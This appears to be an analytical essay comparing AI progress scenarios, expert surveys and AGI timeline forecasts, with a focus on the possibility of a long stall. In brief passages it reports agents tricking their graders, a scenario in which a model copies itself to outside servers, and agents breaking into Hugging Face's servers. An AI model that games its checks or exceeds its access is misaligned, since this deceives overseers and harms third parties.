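| UK: Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 | AI automates AI research | Unemployment above recession levels | Boom |
| CFG: Plateau | Levels off by 2027 | Data runs short, and agents trick their checkers | Cheap, narrow tools spread | Dries up |
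| CFG: Big AI | Capable agents that need supervision | More chips and longer reasoning | Gradual job losses in desk work | Concentrated in a few US companies |
| CFG: Diplomacy | Rapid progress, then restrictions | A system escapes and alarms governments | Desk work changes quickly by 2029 | Public money for safety research |
| CFG: Arms race | Rapid and partly secret progress | Rivalry between the US and China | Junior programmers lose their jobs first | State projects |
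| CFG: Take-off | AI systems run whole organisations | AI automates AI research by 2028 | Unemployment jumps in 2029 | Very large data centres pay off |

The OECD's scenarios focus on what the systems can do, so they include little about employment. In all five futures where progress stops or slows, people keep using AI, and in most they use it more. This fits the plateau view much better than the collapse view, but it is an assumption of the scenarios, not evidence for them.

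The causes of a fall in investment are more varied. In CFG's Plateau, investors leave because the technology disappoints them and the economy is weak. In Open Frontier, the leading companies lose value because cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download, are good enough for most businesses. This second kind of crash would hurt the companies trying to build AGI even while their products worked well.

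The UK's scenarios also include slowdowns but not stagnation, because the frontier keeps advancing in all of them. GO-Science scores capability from 1 to 5, and even a score of 1 means systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026. In Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and helps discover drugs, but it still can't retain many of the skills it learns after release.

Slow Burn includes a version of the delayed-jump view. In its outlook to 2040, developers search for new designs that depend less on scale, and a sudden breakthrough may catch institutions unprepared because they have become used to slow progress.

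### Inside "Progress Stalls"

The OECD's first scenario comes closest to stagnation as defined here. In it, the best systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025, with better interfaces and more applications. They have broad knowledge but still make things up. They can do some university-level mathematics, but they struggle with unfamiliar problems and lose track of long tasks. Their memory is limited to notes and a large context, and robots can do little outside tightly controlled environments.

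Hobbs and colleagues give several ways for this to happen:

- Larger models, or more training in reasoning, stop bringing new abilities.
- Laboratories can't get enough chips or data to keep growing.
- Investment drops sharply.
- Public caution or government policy stops the work, whether or not anyone intended that.

They also allow for a technical stall while investment stays high and the public is happy with AI. The scenario therefore covers both the collapse view and the plateau view, so a reader who finds it plausible may be thinking of either.

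Their historical comparison is with passenger aircraft. Speeds rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, because drag increases steeply near the speed of sound. The comparison suits the plateau view well, because it shows that a technology can level off below what engineers can build when further improvement isn't worth paying for. Concorde later flew at about twice that speed, but few airlines wanted it, while ordinary jets got cheaper to fly in and carried far more people.

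The same authors give two reasons to doubt that progress would stop completely. Past rates of discovery suggest that somebody will find useful new algorithms between 2025 and 2030, and larger training runs would probably bring at least small gains, even if the results were disappointing.

The OECD describes the variations by scoring AI on nine abilities from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every ability, and in the main stall scenario the best systems still do in 2030. In a variation called "AI as a Narrow Tool", only the problem-solving score changes, rising from 2 to 3 because developers find ways to train systems for coding, mathematics and other narrow tasks. In "Simple AI Agents", only the score for monitoring one's own reasoning changes, rising from 2 to 3, which is enough for an agent to carry out simple jobs on a computer fairly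 reliably.

### Inside "Progress Accelerates"

At the other extreme, systems score 5 on language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, self-monitoring, learning and vision by 2030, but only 4 on handling objects and on acting independently in the physical world. They pursue broad goals for as long as necessary, adjust them when circumstances change, and learn on the job. The historical comparison is DNA sequencing, whose cost fell faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020 as new methods replaced old ones.

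This scenario also has two variations. In "Superintelligence", the two physical scores are 5 and the other seven go beyond the scale. In "Artificial General Intelligence", all nine scores are 5, so the OECD's AGI requires robots as capable as people. If AGI is instead defined as a system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, the main scenario has already reached it.

Part of the acceleration comes from scaling and new ideas, and the rest comes from AI's help with AI research. The evidence on that help was mixed when Hobbs and colleagues collected it in 2025. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, programmers with AI assistants completed 26% more tasks. In another trial, experienced programmers working on code they knew well were about 20% slower with AI, though they believed it had sped them up. These trials used tools that are now old, but the programmers'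 mistaken belief is still a reason for caution about what laboratories report.

### Four rules for the same curve

For each scenario, the OECD gives the length of software task that the best system would complete with a 50% success rate in mid-2030, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The calculation starts from late 2025, when this length was about two hours and had been doubling every seven months.

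| Scenario | Rule | Doublings in 57 months | Task length in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | One more doubling, then none | 1 | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 4.7 | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | One doubling every seven months | 8.1 | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 16 | Over a month |

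A day in the table appears to be 24 hours long, since 8.1 doublings turn two hours into about 560 hours. Two "days" would then be 48 hours of human work, which is more than a normal working week.

"Over a month" is a great understatement. Sixteen doublings turn two hours into about 131,000, or some 65 years of full-time work by one person. If the rule held for ever, all the remaining doublings would fit into a limited time:

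7 + 7 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.9² + … = 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months

The horizon would become infinite in the second half of 2031. This calculation has the same form as the simple model of an intelligence explosion, but it includes no AI researchers and only assumes that each doubling is a little quicker than the last. Small changes in that assumption make an enormous difference within five years. The gap between the third and fourth scenarios is far larger than the gaps between the first three combined.

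### What 2026 did to the stall scenarios

The OECD's four-hour ceiling for a stall was out of date in the month it appeared. GO-Science cites METR's estimate that the best system had a 50% time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, three times that ceiling. METR's newer set of tasks explains some of the difference. On those tasks GPT-5, from August 2025, has a horizon of 214 minutes, so a system twice as good would reach about seven hours, still well below 12.

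It is also ahead of "Progress Continues". If the horizon doubled every four months from February 2026, it would reach 24 days of human work around the end of 2027, two and a half years before the OECD's date. METR can no longer measure horizons this long reliably, so nobody knows whether the horizon is growing this fast.

The stall figure looks less implausible on real work. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks, so their 50% horizon on that work was probably below four hours. However, their success rate on those tasks had doubled since March, which would not happen in a stall.

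Several of the AI weaknesses described in the stall scenario remain in late 2026. Systems rely on notes instead of continual learning, they make things up, and robots fail at most household tasks. The scenario was wrong about when progress would stop, but it may be right about which abilities are hardest. Hobbs and colleagues mention that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then level off, and nothing observed in 2026 rules that out.

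CFG's Plateau is easier to test, because it has dated events. In that scenario:

- Progress has levelled off further by late 2026. In fact, scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply between March and September.
- Investors have become reluctant to fund huge training facilities. In fact, Anthropic's share sale in November set a record, although AI shares had been falling for weeks.
- Synthetic data is expensive and doesn't help much. In fact, it has helped a lot wherever software can check the answers.
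- Agents learn to trick the programs that grade them. This was correct, and the problem turned out to be worse than in the scenario, where serious incidents are still rare in 2026.

CFG's Take-off was more accurate about 2026. In it, AI agents have doubled the speed of work on algorithms by mid-2026, but a shortage of chips for experiments limits the overall speedup to about 1.5 times. Anthropic's report that it had not seen a sustained doubling of its pace is consistent with this. In CFG's Diplomacy, a model copies itself to outside servers in late 2027, and the US president calls on companies to pause the release of new systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers more than a year before that date, and OpenAI paused some of its training without a presidential request.

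This is weak evidence for an intelligence explosion, because Take-off and Big AI open quite similarly, with useful agents, rising revenue and fast progress in software. They diverge later, depending on whether agents learn to choose good research ideas. A year that resembles the opening of Take-off is therefore mostly evidence against Plateau. The UK's slow scenarios have not been tested yet, because their slowdowns begin after 2028.

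### Slow, moderate or rapid

The best-known attempt to put odds on such scenarios is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. It repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). An early round asked how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by the end of 2030.

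Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. That scenario matches some claims by industry leaders, who expected human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. A summary quoted below the Effective Altruism Forum post *Introducing LEAP* gives a 28% chance of slow progress, in which AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. This leaves about 49% for moderate progress.

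A commenter there objected that these are at most the probabilities that each scenario will match reality better than the other two, not the probabilities of the scenarios themselves. According to the commenter, the Forecasting Research Institute agreed to correct its report. The wording of the question raises a further difficulty, because it asked what percentage of the panel would say at the end of 2030 that each scenario was the best match. A panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the others to call it rapid, should still answer 25% for rapid.

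Many people probably answered as if the question were about the scenarios themselves, so the figures are still a rough guide to opinion. But they include no separate estimate for stagnation. The slow scenario already includes noticeable progress beyond 2025, and it was the closest option for a panellist who expected the frontier to stop advancing altogether. The 28% therefore combines stagnation with a slowdown, and most of it may well come from people who expected a slowdown.

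An average also hides how much the experts disagreed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. For example, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The figure was 81% for the most optimistic quarter of the experts and 30% for the most pessimistic quarter.

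The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven. If Levent Alpoge's proof holds up, AI met the condition in 2026. At a constant yearly rate, a 60% chance over 15 years is only about 6% a year, so the median expert would have found such an early success surprising. One surprise wouldn't prove that the forecast was bad, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* cites an earlier finding that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three well-known tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

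Panels have tended to underestimate how well AI would do on tests, but *AI 2027*, which forecast an intelligence explosion, predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. Shifting every forecast toward rapid progress would therefore be too simple. A sensible correction might move the two groups' forecasts closer together, though they would still be far apart.

### Five dates and four definitions

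Published dates for AGI seem to show enormous disagreement. The central estimates below run from 2028 to 2050.

| Who | What has to exist | Condition | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | It arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | The same | It arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system that passes a short list of tests | None | August 2028 |
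| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system that passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | None | October 2032 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI that a leading company would keep for coding even if it had to dismiss its programmers | AI develops as fast as is technically possible | Slightly before mid-2028 |

The LEAP dates come from a spring 2026 survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Each Metaculus date combines the views of roughly 1,800 or 1,900 people as of late July 2026. The AI Futures Project's latest figure is from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which made the group's dates slightly earlier. The update uses a broader base of evidence than the earlier model, which relied on METR's time horizons.

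Kokotajlo's date, both Metaculus dates and the LEAP experts' 2050 are compatible, because much of the 22-year range may reflect differences in how strict the definitions are. AI might take over programming in 2028, be unable to assemble a model car until 2032, and remain worse than the best tax lawyers and psychotherapists until 2050. The LEAP definition is especially strict, because it isn't met as long as people remain better in even one occupation.

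The median LEAP panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The panel's even-chance date of 2050 assumes that this happens. Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel gives AGI by 2050 a chance of roughly 40%, and the date with an even chance overall must be some years later. This calculation treats the panel as one person, which is only approximately right. A newspaper report that "experts expect AGI in 2050" would omit both the condition and the typical panellist's 20% doubt that it will be met.

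Kokotajlo's forecast, by contrast, assumes no long pause, so someone who expects one could accept his forecast and still expect automated coding in the 2030s.

None of these dates is a forecast of an intelligence explosion or of stagnation. Progress could be slow after an early date, or there could be a sudden jump at a late one, as Steven Byrnes expects. A late date also doesn't imply that frontier AI will stop improving in the meantime.

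### Odds on the explosion itself

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers how likely they think the argument for an intelligence explosion is to be broadly correct. The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. In 2023, 29% of respondents thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24% thought the odds about even, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

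The survey respondents also estimated how soon machines that had reached human level would become vastly better than people at every profession. In 2022 the median respondent gave a 10% chance of this within two years and a 60% chance within 30. These answers are now mostly of historical interest, because the respondents had not seen reasoning models or agents that write most of a laboratory's code.

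They are also hard to compare with more recent estimates. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated a probability of about 60% that AI-run research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. Their estimate concerns a threefold speed-up in AI for a year, whereas AI Impacts asked about a tenfold speed-up in technology as a whole. Someone who thinks factories and clinical trials will hold back most technologies could give 60% to the first and 10% to the second.

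Both questions suppose that AI can already do the research. For anyone thinking about a failed attempt, it would be more useful to know how the odds change with a system's measured abilities. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study in which eight specialists in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters estimated the chance of a rapid acceleration from automated AI research, supposing that AI systems had achieved various results on tests. With only 18 participants, the estimates are weak evidence. But unlike a forecast of a single date, the method could show which test result would persuade a sceptic.

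The Forecasting Research Institute has since used conditional forecasts for a related purpose. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists judged many of the risks separately for different speeds of AI progress. Comparing their answers partly shows how much extra danger they attribute to rapid progress. An overall forecast can't show this because it combines their views on speed with their views on danger.

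Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind think, with low confidence, that AI is more likely to level off before AGI, or to pass beyond it fairly smoothly, than to halt at AGI. This seems reasonable, because there is no particular reason for an obstacle to machine progress to lie at the level human brains reach. The best counterargument is that models learn from human text, which could hold them near the level of the people who wrote it. Training by trial and error has weakened that argument, since it lets systems find solutions that nobody wrote down.

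If the judgement is right, stagnation that begins before AGI deserves the most attention. In that kind of stagnation, a laboratory would have a capable system that fell short of AGI and no clear way to improve it.

### Who models a long stall

Stagnation gets much less attention than this would justify. Frontier AI progress stops in two of the 14 scenarios and slows in three. AI-run research produces very rapid progress in another three, and it contributes a good deal to CFG's Diplomacy and Arms race scenarios.

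Each of CFG's scenarios has two endings, and only one of the ten endings, in Plateau, has a technical limit that lasts. In that scenario, a fictional company called FrontierAI makes a last attempt with five times as much computing power as any public model has used. In one ending, the new system is only slightly better, AI shares crash, and the company's chief executive mentions a possible AI winter. In the other, the attempt succeeds, rivals copy it within months, and criminals soon have capable agents of their own.

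The stalls are also short. In Slow Burn, the market correction comes in 2028 and is mostly over by 2030. In CFG's version, shares crash after the middle of 2027 and optimism begins to return in 2028. By Thomas Haigh's account, the slump after the 1980s boom lasted about two decades. A scenario that ends in 2030 cannot show a slump that long. If a stall began at the start of 2029 and had a 7% chance of ending in any given year, it would still be going at the end of 2030 in 86% of cases, and its median length would be almost ten years.

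The difference is even larger in quantitative work. Economists and AI researchers have built several models of how AI-run research could speed itself up, and they debate the value of r to one decimal place. The OECD's calculation for stagnation consists of one doubling followed by none. Whitfill and colleagues' model of slower growth in computing comes closest to a proper treatment, but it describes a slowdown rather than stagnation. Sarma and colleagues at RAND considered another AI winter plausible but did not develop the scenario.

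A useful model of stagnation would need at least three estimates: how far spending falls after a disappointment, how much research on algorithms slows as a result, and how likely someone is to find the missing idea in each later year. None of these looks harder to estimate than r. People who worry about the risks of AI have a good reason to study the explosion first, since it would leave the least time to react. But a long stall would matter a lot to lenders who had financed data centres and to governments that had planned budgets around growth from AI. The stall might also end in a sudden jump, because whoever found the missing idea would have a large stock of chips ready to use.
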